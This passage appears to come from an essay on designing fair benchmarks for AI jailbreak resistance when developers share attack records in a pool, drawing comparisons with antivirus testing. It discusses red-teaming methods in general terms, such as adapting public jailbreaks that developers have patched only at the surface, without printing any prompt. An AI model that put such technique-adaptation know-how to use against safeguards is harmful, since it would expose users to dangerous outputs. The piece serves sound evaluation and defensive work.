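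That 12-point gap is partly fair, because the member's customers are safer from those 300 attacks and a buyer may reasonably care about that. But the score would also pressure developers to join. If the existing members controlled admission, they could keep a competitor out and then advertise its lower score. That would invite the complaints made by both NSS Labs and the vendors that lost access to VirusTotal's verdicts, and it would raise antitrust concerns.

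Testers could hold back some of the pool's new records from members until after the test. This would make the comparison fairer, but members would stay exposed to attacks that the testers already knew about. A short delay might be acceptable for a jailbreak that produces spam, but a fairer comparison would not justify even a day's delay for one that produces weapons instructions.

Publishing two scores is a better solution. One would cover attacks that members had received from the pool at least 30 days earlier. Members should do almost perfectly on these, and any member that didn't would have to explain why it hadn't used the warnings. The other would cover attacks that no developer had seen, and only this score should decide the ranking. Testers could get new attacks from contests or by adapting records from the pool. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks because they expected developers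 to have patched the exact wording but not always the underlying technique.

A developer shouldn't get credit for blocking attacks it contributed, just as an antivirus vendor's own samples shouldn't count towards its score. Non-members should be able to request the relevant records once a test is over, at least for the attacks that worked on their models. The outside body that already stores the full jailbreaks could run the part of the test that uses pooled attacks and send testers only the results, so fewer organisations would hold the dangerous text. Testers would still need to audit a sample of that body's work, particularly if developers fund it.

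After each round, testers should send their new attacks to the pool and stop using them for the ranking. Finding new attacks for the next round is expensive, but reusing the old ones would mostly measure which developers had already seen them.
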